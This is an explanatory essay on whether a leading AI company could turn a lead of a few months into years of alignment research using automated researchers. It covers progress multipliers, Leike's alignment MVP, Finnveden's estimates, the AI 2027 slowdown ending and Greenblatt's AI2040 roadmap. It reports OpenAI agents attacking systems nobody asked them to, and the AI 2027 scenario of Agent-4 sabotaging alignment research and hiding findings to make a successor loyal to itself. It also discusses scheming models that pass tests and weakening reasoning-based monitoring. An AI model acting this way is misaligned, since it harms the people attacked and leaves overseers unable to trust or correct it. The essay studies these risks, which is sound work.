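# Automated alignment research as a multiplier on a short AI lead

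## What a lead is and how faster research would stretch it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and checking whether they do. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that does this work with little human direction, proposing ideas, running experiments and reporting the results. Because such agents work quickly and many copies can run at once, people in the field have suggested that a company some months ahead of its rivals could stop making its systems more capable, use its existing systems for alignment research, and perhaps get through years of research before anyone caught up.

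### Why a developer might stop

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, splits alignment in two. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. Value alignment is harder. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting it over an enormous number of training steps, rather than writing it line by line. They reward the behaviour they want and have to hope that what the system learns carries over to new situations.

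Sometimes training carries over only in part. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki observes that the agents kept to one boundary from their training, since they did not try to manipulate people, but still did other things that plainly went against its spirit. So a large part of alignment research consists of testing systems and watching them while they work. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before answering. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less as its models improve.

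Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* starts from the idea that making AI systems safe could take a huge amount of work if they are far more intelligent than people. The time for that work may be short, and AI systems are meanwhile taking over more of the research that makes AI more capable. Human researchers are slow and scarce, so if only they do alignment research, they will probably not finish in time unless someone slows capabilities development. Carlsmith wants both to automate alignment research and to restrain capabilities. A company that paused capabilities work to let its AI agents do alignment research would be doing both.

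A pause would have been less useful a few years ago. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that when people discussed a slowdown in 2023, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

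Both men would prefer the leading companies to slow down together. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one such scheme from Pachocki, in which each company would commit not to cross a common capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. If every company kept to the limit, none would lose its place by waiting. A company that stops alone has only as long as its rivals need to catch up.

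### How things stand in late 2026

The best agents can now do research tasks that would take a person days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long a person would need for them, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks of about one working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do much better on outcome-gradable tasks, which a program can score, than on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which experts may reasonably disagree. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met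 Epoch's standard for an employee.

The leading laboratories are also close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one number. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so which laboratory is ahead depends on the skill. Scores like these cover only public models, and the companies also have unreleased ones.

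### Lead, labour and progress

A lead is the calendar time the nearest follower needs to reach the leader's current capabilities. A follower is a developer that is behind the leader but would overtake it if the leader stopped. Capabilities research is the work of making AI systems more able. A leader spends its lead by holding back this research while still ahead and using the time for safety.

Suppose that company A has a system in January that company B will match in April. A's lead is three months. If A holds back during January and works on safety instead, it has about two months of lead left. If it holds back until April, the lead is gone. A never knows its lead exactly, because the April date is a forecast of B's progress. A lead in this sense is not quite what executives mean by a commercial lead. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has several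 times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A company can lose customers this way without falling behind in capability.

How much research fits into those three months depends on how much AI speeds it up, which people measure in two ways that are easy to confuse. The labour multiplier is how many times more research labour a developer has with AI than with its human staff alone. The progress multiplier is how many times more progress the research makes per calendar month than it would with human researchers alone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the progress multiplier for research on AI software by comparing the time needed with and without AI. If five weeks without AI help would bring as much progress as one week with it, the multiplier is five. The same definition works for alignment research.

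The progress multiplier is usually the smaller of the two. Suppose a laboratory has 50 researchers and one computing cluster, which can run 20 experiments a week. If it hires 450 more people of the same quality and buys no new machines, it has ten times the labour but can still run only 20 experiments a week. The larger staff will choose those experiments with more care, catch more errors before a run starts and get more out of each result, so progress will speed up, but by less than tenfold. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to learn which of their ideas are any good, and that it takes researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

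A rough formula for this comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis of productivity figures that Anthropic had published:

progress multiplier = (labour multiplier)^0.55 × (compute multiplier)^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same cluster, the compute multiplier is 1 and progress goes about 3.5 times faster. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also regards labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would give a speedup of anywhere from 2 to 5 times. The formula also counts labour in the most favourable way, as if every employee did everything ten times faster. Ten times as many employees would add less, because they have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the means of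 dividing and recombining work as a separate scarce input, so beyond a certain point extra researchers add nothing until someone finds a better way to coordinate them.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, this would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). Under Redwood's formula, with no extra computing power, research would then go about 1.8 times faster. Kwa gives this as his personal view, and some colleagues disagree. Some of the new code may also be padding or of little use.

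By the autumn, estimates were higher. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

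Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labour multiplier needed to produce that doubling. Models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs, so to double the overall pace, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, the labour multiplier has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required multiplier to roughly ten by Cotra's estimate. Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic probably enlarged its computing budget for research at the same time. In that case, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and the labour multiplier need not be so high.

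These figures all describe capabilities research. No comparable estimate exists for alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner have built and tested automated alignment researchers, and they concede in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that it is hard to measure whether such agents speed up the field.

### The simple sum

With the terms in place, the idea of stretching a lead comes down to one multiplication:

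research time bought = months of lead spent × progress multiplier

With a three-month lead and a progress multiplier of 20, a company would get 60 months, or five years, of human-paced work done in those three months. "Human-paced" here means at the rate the company's own researchers would manage without AI, on the computers they already have. The 20 is just an illustrative round number. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in 2025 that AI as good as the best human researchers, but faster and in many copies, would bring a multiplier of 25 in AI software research.

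The multiplier can change over time. If the agents need a month to get going and then improve, three months at 10, 20 and 30 times the normal pace also add up to 60 months of research. But using the labour multiplier in place of the progress multiplier gives the wrong answer. By Redwood's formula, 20 times the labour on an unchanged cluster makes progress only about 5.2 times as fast, so three months yield less than 16 months of research instead of 60. If a company quotes a speed-up without saying which kind it means, its estimate of research time could be off by a factor of about four.

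Even if the multiplier is right, there are four reasons to doubt the calculation. Some of the work is serial, so each step must wait for the result of an earlier one, and extra workers do not shorten it. People have to check what the agents produce before relying on it, and the checking may take longer than the research did. The leader's own capabilities teams can use the same agents, perhaps to greater effect, in which case the dangers would grow faster than the means of dealing with them. Followers also have AI, and if it speeds them up, the lead will run out sooner than the leader expected.

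People disagree about what to do with a lead, largely because they differ in how seriously they take these doubts, and they hold four main views. Some think a few months can be enough, because with a large multiplier alignment research could get far enough for a safe handoff, the point at which a developer lets AI systems manage further AI development, including its safety. Others expect the speed-up to be useful but small, because so much of the work will still go at the pace of experiments and people. A third group fears that faster research could mislead the people relying on it, because they would have many results and no dependable way to tell which were sound. A fourth group would use a lead mainly to gain more time, for instance by having the agents gather evidence of danger that might persuade rivals and governments to slow down too.

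## The case that a few months can be enough

People who think a lead of a few months could be enough point to differences between AI systems and human researchers. A company that has trained one capable system already has the hardware to run thousands of copies of it. Each copy can think faster than a person and work day and night. If judging research is easier than producing it, a small human staff can pick out the good work from far more research than it could produce itself. The optimists rely on these claims to different degrees.

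### From the alignment MVP to Superalignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building an "alignment MVP", short for minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. It would be an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts, but no better, and aligned well enough for people to trust it with that one job. Leike worried that people might be unable to find a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. The MVP would not have to find one straight away. It would help align a somewhat more capable successor, which would help align the next system, and so on. A company would therefore have a much smaller job to finish during its lead than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

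Leike thought human-level ability would be enough because machines work faster than people and can try more things in parallel. He wondered what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. His team had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and with an automated researcher it could pursue more of them by buying chips. He also thought the system could be useful without being perfectly aligned. It would not need open internet access, for example, or have to tell its users everything it knew.

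All of this requires people to be able to recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Leike argued that if people cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, they will not know which of their human colleagues' proposals to adopt either. That is partly right, but human colleagues are less likely than AI systems to mislead them on purpose. Leike later acknowledged that a capable system might present its results so that anyone who acted on them would give it more power.

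OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. To check whether they could trust the system, the researchers planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models. They also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether their tests caught them.

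When Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed him that month, Leike explained where a large multiplier would come from. He expected AI to take over one type of task after another, while people concentrated on whatever was left. To get a hundred or a thousand times the research output, he said, AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The reasoning is simple:

largest possible multiplier = 1 ÷ (share of the work left to people)

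If people still have to do 10% of the work, output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI does the other 90% instantly. If they have to do 1%, the limit is a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

In the same interview Leike spoke of automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Doing even one thousand years of work in a week would take about 52,000 people. Leike was describing what people might need more than making a forecast. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would at some point improve noticeably from week to week, as the game-playing system AlphaGo once had, a pace human researchers could never match.

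Leike had two further reasons for optimism. First, large training runs take months, so a company whose AI had just become good enough to do alignment research could use it for some months before a much more capable successor arrived. Second, an automated alignment researcher does not have to compete for customers. If safety precautions make a chatbot less capable, users may switch to a rival's, but a research system with the same handicap is still useful because there are few human researchers to hire instead.

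He relied most on the claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it, a claim other researchers dispute. He told Filan that it takes much less effort to recognise a paper with a good idea and good results than to write one. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that this was why automating even parts of alignment research could give people "a lot of leverage".

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike said the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but people familiar with the team's work said the team never received it (Kahn, 2024). According to Quartz, the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and one source said OpenAI never made clear whether the promise meant 20% a year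 for four years or 5% a year. By August, several more researchers had left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner (Fortune, 2024).

So the plan never got a proper trial. What happened to it still matters to anyone who hopes to use a lead this way, because automated researchers can only do alignment research if the company gives them the computing power. OpenAI now has the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September 2026 it said publicly that it was making strong progress. Fortune (2026) noted that some people hope AI systems of this kind will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

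### Finnveden's calculation

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much labour a lead could provide. He imagined a cautious group of developers that keeps its lead until any further advance would carry a serious risk of AI taking over, then stops capabilities research and puts all its effort into alignment.

Finnveden's main point is that training a large model takes so much computing power that the same machines can afterwards run a huge number of copies. His calculation goes like this:

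1. A developer trains a model for a year on a quarter of all the AI chips that existed in early 2023. By the usual rule for matching a model's size to its training data, that is enough for a model with 11 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
2. Once training ends, the same chips can generate about 23 million tokens a second. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.
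3. Finnveden supposes that 100 tokens advance alignment research as much as one second of a human researcher's work. The chips then do the work of 230,000 people at any moment.
4. A single copy writes about 50 tokens a second. If ten copies share the 100 tokens and write ten each, they finish in a fifth of a second, five times as fast as the person. They also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes them 15 times as fast.
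5. Each month of lead is therefore worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

Finnveden's final estimate seems too low. He gets 15,000 by dividing 230,000 by 15, but the 230,000 are people who work 24 hours a day, while the 15 months consist of eight-hour days. If everyone works eight-hour days, the same assumptions give about 46,000 researchers.

His larger figure, 1.5 million researchers working for 15 months, assumes a bigger model. The developer uses 1,000 times as much computation to train it and finishes in four months instead of twelve, so it needs 3,000 times the computing power. Under the same rule, the extra computation goes equally into a larger model and more data, about 32 times as much of each. A copy of the larger model costs 32 times as much to run, so the number of copies rises by less than the computing power:

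3,000 times the computing power ÷ 32 times the cost per copy ≈ 100 times as many copies

A hundred times 15,000 is 1.5 million. This would take about 750 times the capacity of all the AI chips in the world in early 2023, so the smaller figure is a better guide to what a single company might manage soon. Even the smaller figure equals roughly 4,400 years of human work per week, which is the "thousands of years" Leike hoped for.

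The result depends on the exchange rate of 100 tokens to one second of human research, a number Finnveden admits he more or less made up. If one second of human research took 1,000 tokens instead, the total labour would fall by nine tenths. If each copy had to write all 100 tokens in sequence, the total labour would stay the same, but there would be ten times as many researchers, each doing only 1.5 months of work per month instead of 15. That would be much worse for research in which every step depends on the one before.

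Finnveden also assumes that all the chips run copies of the AI, which leaves none for experiments. A laboratory that wanted to test its ideas would have to run fewer copies or find more machines. His numbers are therefore estimates of how much thinking a laboratory could do during its lead, and the progress multiplier would be far lower than a reader might infer from them. But he assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the pause. If the developers could make their models more productive without making them more dangerous, for instance by running them more efficiently, he thinks they might get 10 to 1,000 times as many hours of research.

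Finnveden thought such a workforce would be fairly easy to supervise. With so many copies available, AI would start to contribute more research than people do while each token was still worth less than a second of a researcher's time. Its strength would come from long chains of small, mediocre thoughts, and people could follow each step. He has since conceded that newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, may undermine part of this hope, because their developers may have trained them on the results of whole chains of reasoning rather than on steps that people had approved.

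He lists many problems himself. If the alignment methods depend on human supervisors, the supervisors may be too few or too slow. In his example, AI researchers invent new programming languages and write enormous programs in them, and a person has to decide whether one line contains a security hole. Someone might also steal the model, in which case the leader would lose its whole lead at once and would mainly have helped less careful developers. The leader may also need to sell access to its AI to pay for training, which would give rivals clues about how it works.

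A system may be safe to use before anyone can be confident that it is, so a careful developer would get less work out of its AI than the calculation allows. How much work the developer can safely hand over also depends on how much alignment research it did beforehand. A well-meaning organisation could also easily misjudge when to stop or when it was safe to go on. Finnveden concludes that automated alignment research could rescue an otherwise hopeless situation, but that having to count on it would be frightening. He expects superintelligence to be only years or months away by the time AI can speed up alignment research more than threefold. He would much rather developers slowed down together and used the AI with time to spare.

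### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

Finnveden counts researchers without saying what they would discover. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagined those discoveries month by month in *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain uses its lead to work on alignment. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

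In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a two-month lead in September 2027. It runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Multiplying those numbers gives the labour of 15 million people, but progress is only 50 times faster because the company does not have enough chips to run all the copies' experiments. That figure is for research on AI software, and alignment research might speed up less.

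Then the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and the committee that oversees the company votes six to four to slow down. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only about ten people on the project who have spent at least a year thinking about how to align superhuman AI, so it brings in several dozen from outside. They question separate copies of Agent-4, which can no longer coordinate their stories, and catch them in contradictions. Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret AI systems' inner workings, and had hidden this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

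The team next builds Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. This makes it less capable, and it is still misaligned, but it cannot plot much without someone noticing. The researchers try out training methods on it, read its reasoning to see which goals it has picked up, and change the training again.

| Month | OpenBrain's system and its progress multiplier | Lead over DeepCent | Alignment |
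|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, 50 | Two months | Signs of sabotage |
| October 2027 | Agent-4, by now at 70, gives way to Safer-1 at 20 | Shrinking | Researchers can read Safer-1's reasoning |
| December 2027 | Safer-1 | None | Hundreds of researchers try new training methods on Safer-1 |
| January 2028 | Safer-2, about as capable as Agent-4 in October | None | Safer-2 is aligned and readable |
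| February 2028 | Safer-3, 200 | Small; DeepCent's multiplier is 150 | Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's reasoning, but people cannot |

OpenBrain's lead runs out in December, before Safer-2 is ready. OpenBrain pulls ahead again because the US government has meanwhile shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sold it most of their computing power. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. Even in this hopeful story, two months are not quite enough, and the company needs a large reserve of computing power to recover, which most companies could not count on a government to provide.

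OpenBrain has Safer-1 for about two months before Safer-2 arrives. At 20 times the normal pace, that is 40 months of research, or a little over three years. Nobody knows whether that much more research would be enough to align a system as capable as Agent-4. A company can use the multiplier to estimate how much research it can do, but it also has to guess how much it needs, and people who think a few months can be enough are optimistic about both.

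Kokotajlo and colleagues do not assume that good alignment research is easy to recognise. In their other ending, where OpenBrain carries on, the alignment team has many AI assistants but still relies on human judgement, because it cannot trust the assistants to tell real solutions from ones that only look right. In the slowdown ending, people can judge the work because they can read the AI's reasoning. Their ability to do so may be the scenario's most fragile assumption, since Pachocki reports that such reasoning is becoming less valuable at OpenAI.

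The humans in the story also fall behind quite soon. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligent system, Safer-4, and AI systems have written most of the evidence that it is safe. Some of the alignment researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and the company continues. In this ending Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. *AI 2027* warns that the ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. It does not recommend OpenBrain's course, though it says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it.

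### The case in 2026

Leike now works on automated alignment research at Anthropic, again with Kirchner. Both contributed to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which a team of AI agents did better than human researchers on an alignment problem whose outcomes can be graded. According to the paper, running thousands of such agents in parallel could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours.

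This version of the case depends mainly on copies of an agent being cheap to run. Each agent cost about $22 an hour, including the computing power for its experiments, so a thousand would cost roughly half a million dollars a day. A large AI company could easily afford that for a few months. But even with the very small models used in the experiments, a single training run could take nearly two hours. Ten runs that each depended on the last could take most of a day, however many agents there were, and far longer with larger models.

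In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike returns to the idea of the alignment MVP with more confidence. Aligning a superintelligence may be extremely hard, he writes, but people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust even more than themselves to do it well. He expects them to be able to check such a model because it would work in their own field and at their own level. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too, though the argument does not rule out that the problem is too hard for both.

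Leike thinks this researcher is now in sight. During 2025, Anthropic's Claude models took over nearly all the coding in his field and most of the reading of transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. They could also run many standard experiments with little help, and Claude passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to job applicants. Yet the gain in labour was modest. In an informal poll in late 2025, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 to 90 people with the tools are worth 100 without them, the labour multiplier was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The models have improved a great deal since then, but Leike's original plan needed a multiplier in the hundreds or thousands.

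The main obstacle is fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which research ideas are worth pursuing. Leike's colleagues spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise AI on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He suggests several ways around the problem. Researchers can concentrate on the parts of alignment where they already have a score to improve, or write marking schemes for other parts and tighten them whenever the agents find a loophole. They can also train models on examples of good research judgement. Or they can let agents with poor judgement try everything, keep the most interesting findings and have other agents repeat those experiments many times. This last approach makes up for weak judgement with a large volume of work, so it suits a company with plenty of chips and little time.

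Even if none of this works, Leike expects a large gain from automating the engineering, since his team spends very little of its time on decisions that require taste. If those decisions took 2% of the time, automating the rest could let researchers get at most 50 times as much done. A three-month lead could then yield up to 150 months' worth of research, provided that the experiments sped up as much and researchers needed no extra time to read the results. Leike warns against too much optimism. AI has also begun to speed up the research that makes it more capable, and he thinks there may not be much time left to work out how to align superintelligence.

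## The case that the speed-up is useful but small

Some researchers also think a leading company should stop and use its AI for alignment research, but they expect much smaller gains than Leike or Finnveden do. They think AI may make safety research only about three times faster for much of the period that matters, so a few months of lead would yield about a year of research. They would still use the lead this way, because otherwise the company would build more dangerous systems without having done that research.

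### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has worked out much of this position. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts five possible responses to misaligned AI (the title lists only four) by how much political will they need, and so by how much time they leave for safety work.

Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety while AI advances slowly. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a single company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work, then makes a quick, possibly "janky" handoff. Under Plan D, there is almost no lead because the company as a whole has little interest in slowing down. A small team with limited computing power gets what safety research it can out of the AI. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is trying, so the main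 task is to create the political will for a better plan.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's guesses, and the extra years do not account for the whole difference in risk, because governments that can arrange a ten-year delay can also pay for more research and enforce precautions.

If AI triples the pace of safety research, Plan C yields the equivalent of 6 to 27 months of work at human pace, Plan B yields 3 to 9 years, and Plan A yields 30 years. A government that stretched a six-month lead to two years would add as much research as better AI that raised the multiplier from 3 to 12. People who expect a small multiplier therefore have a strong reason to want more time.

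Even so, Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence. People who plan for such bad circumstances can get used to them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a talk in 2023 called *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, and later admitted that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. That figure had come to feel almost comfortable because his own estimate had once been much higher. He credits Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, with making him see the mistake.

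### A roadmap for a company one to twelve months ahead

A more detailed version of Plan C appeared in July 2026 as a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* is by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. Greenblatt and a co-author wrote the supplement, an alignment roadmap, for a world in which governments have not delayed superintelligence. They call it a very rough draft and ask people to treat it as internal research notes. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is someone else's summary, which keeps their ideas but rearranges them.

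The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads and that a less careful competitor will overtake it within one to twelve months. It also assumes that the company's leaders are willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but lean towards continuing and would accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

The plan has four phases. In the first, the company prepares while its AI is still too weak to be a major threat or to transform safety research. This phase ends when AI triples the labour available for AI research, or when it can do virtually everything a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025.

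During the second phase, the company keeps making its AI more capable and gets as much safety work out of it as it can. The AI may by then be able to scheme, which means hiding its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Anthropic may already have reached this phase. Cotra estimates a labour multiplier of roughly ten, which would put Anthropic well past the threshold, but Kwa's estimate of 2.8 for spring 2026 would put it just short.

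The third phase is the pause, in which the company stops improving its AI's general abilities and uses up most of its lead. The pause ends with the handoff. In the fourth phase, the AI systems are in charge, and the people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy.

### Why the pause comes late

The roadmap would normally have the pause start at the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work. An AI at that level could take over both AI research and safety research if people also managed to align it and improve some of its narrower skills, which is the purpose of the pause.

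A company can use each month of its lead only once, so it does better to use it when its AI is most helpful. Four months of work yield 12 months of research at three times the normal pace and 32 months at eight times. Waiting also lets researchers study the kind of system they are worried about instead of a weaker one. The summary's author pieced this argument together because the roadmap's own explanation seemed fuzzy. The author also points out its unstated assumption that building such a system is much less dangerous than going beyond it.

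The roadmap suggests that the company would probably gain little by waiting even longer, because human understanding would probably set the pace at this stage. A smarter AI could produce more research, but it would have to stop until people had followed the work well enough to be sure it was right. The roadmap supports going further if someone finds a reliable way to keep more capable systems from scheming.

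They would stop earlier if the company could no longer contain its AI safely, or if its lead were long enough for two pauses. Poor security might also justify slowing down early. If competitors advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, they will slow down when the leader does, so the leader loses little by slowing down early.

### Why some lead has to remain

Competitors are still catching up after the handoff. The AI systems now in charge have to make sure that each generation they build is as trustworthy as the last, which may make them slower than a competitor that takes no such care. The roadmap describes four possible responses. The leader could give its alignment methods away, which would help only if they were easy enough for competitors to adopt. It could also advance faster than its competitors, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. All of this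 takes time, so a company with a six-month lead might pause for five months and keep one month of its lead.

A longer pause gives researchers more time to find out whether the AI is scheming and, if it is, to fix it, but also makes it more likely that a competitor will overtake the company. The company should pause for longer if alignment turns out to be harder than expected, and for less time if competitors are closer than it thought.

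The authors also consider spending the whole lead and letting a competitor pass, which they call "self immolation". The company could then put everything into safety and offer the results to whoever ends up making the handoff. Giving up first place would also show governments that it meant its warnings. The authors doubt that chief executives would agree to this or that competitors would use the methods properly, but suspect that it may look obviously right in hindsight.

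They write that under the main plan a misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome", because a company with so little time cannot reach a high degree of safety or even learn much about how large the remaining risk is. They think the company should still go ahead in some dangerous situations, because other developers would pose a greater danger. A company could use that argument to excuse almost anything, and it holds only if the leader is more careful than its followers. They also expect actual companies to do worse than the plan, by pushing capabilities past the point where they should have paused and gradually ceding control to the AI without ever deciding to.

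### What the company would do with the time

Like Leike's alignment MVP, the AI that comes out of the pause only has to be good enough to continue the work. Greenblatt wants it to be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects. He calls this being in a "Basin of Good Deference".

If the company gets that far, the main limit on research speed goes away. Before the handoff, people have to understand the work as it goes along. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an earlier plan by Anthropic alignment researcher Sam Bowman, pointed out that this changes once people can trust AI systems even on questions whose answers nobody can check. Those systems can then run very fast and do research that requires a long series of steps, without anyone inspecting each one. On this view, a small speed-up may be enough if it gets the company to the point where a large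 one is safe to use.

The research is mostly trial and error. Researchers write tests of how the AI behaves, train it to do better on some of them, and hold others back to see whether the improvement carries over. A scheming AI can behave well in the tests, which makes the results meaningless. So the researchers first need a way to prevent scheming, and they look for one by studying models they have caught scheming or deliberately made to behave like schemers. They may run out of time before they have done enough rounds of this. Or the method may fail without anyone noticing, in which case extra months would mainly make the company more confident.

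The AI also has to be good at conceptual research, where right answers are hard to tell from plausible ones. The roadmap has some ingenious ideas for training this. Researchers could give an AI only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy hold up in hindsight. They could test whether it rediscovers results that safety researchers have never published. Or they could have it design rockets without testing them, and then build them. The hope is that careful reasoning in these fields would carry over to alignment. But much of this training would also make the AI generally more capable, so the company would be doing some capabilities research in the name of safety. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the team that wrote the scenario agreed that making AI this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the team had thought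 about it more carefully.

### Where the factor of three comes from

The roadmap treats safety research as the product of labour, computing power and judgement. AI mainly adds labour. It will probably add less to safety research than to capabilities research, because safety questions are more confused and the answers are harder to verify. Good taste in safety research is also rare, with few examples to learn from. But safety research probably depends less on computing power, so each extra unit of labour should go further.

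An estimate in the roadmap combines these considerations into one number. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* attributes it to Greenblatt, though its author is only presuming that it is his. As AI goes from tripling the labour in AI research to multiplying it by 15, safety research goes about three times faster on average. The upper figure corresponds to a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best people. One version of the estimate uses a formula:

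safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

An AI research speed-up of 3 then gives a safety speed-up of about 1.9, and 15 gives about 5.1. Each time the research speed-up doubles, the safety speed-up grows by only half. If the research speed-up rises from 3 to 15 by the same percentage every month, the safety speed-up averages about 3.3 over the period, which is consistent with the estimate of three.

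Under Leike's rule that the share of work left to people limits the multiplier, a speed-up of 1.9 is what a laboratory would get if AI did a little under half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. A speed-up of 5.1 would require AI to do about four fifths. Leike was hoping for 99% or more, so much of the disagreement is about how much of the remaining fifth AI will be able to do.

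Nobody has measured the 0.6 exponent. With an exponent of 0.4, the speed-up in safety research would rise from 1.6 to 3 times over the same period, and with 0.8 it would rise from 2.4 to 8.7 times. The 0.6 is there because AI is less useful for safety research than for capabilities research, while the 0.55 in Redwood's formula allows for limited computing power.

The threefold estimate for "safety R&D acceleration" could mean either more labour or faster progress. If it means three times the labour, Redwood's formula implies progress only 1.8 times as fast on the same computers, and a three-month pause would bring about five and a half months of research instead of nine.

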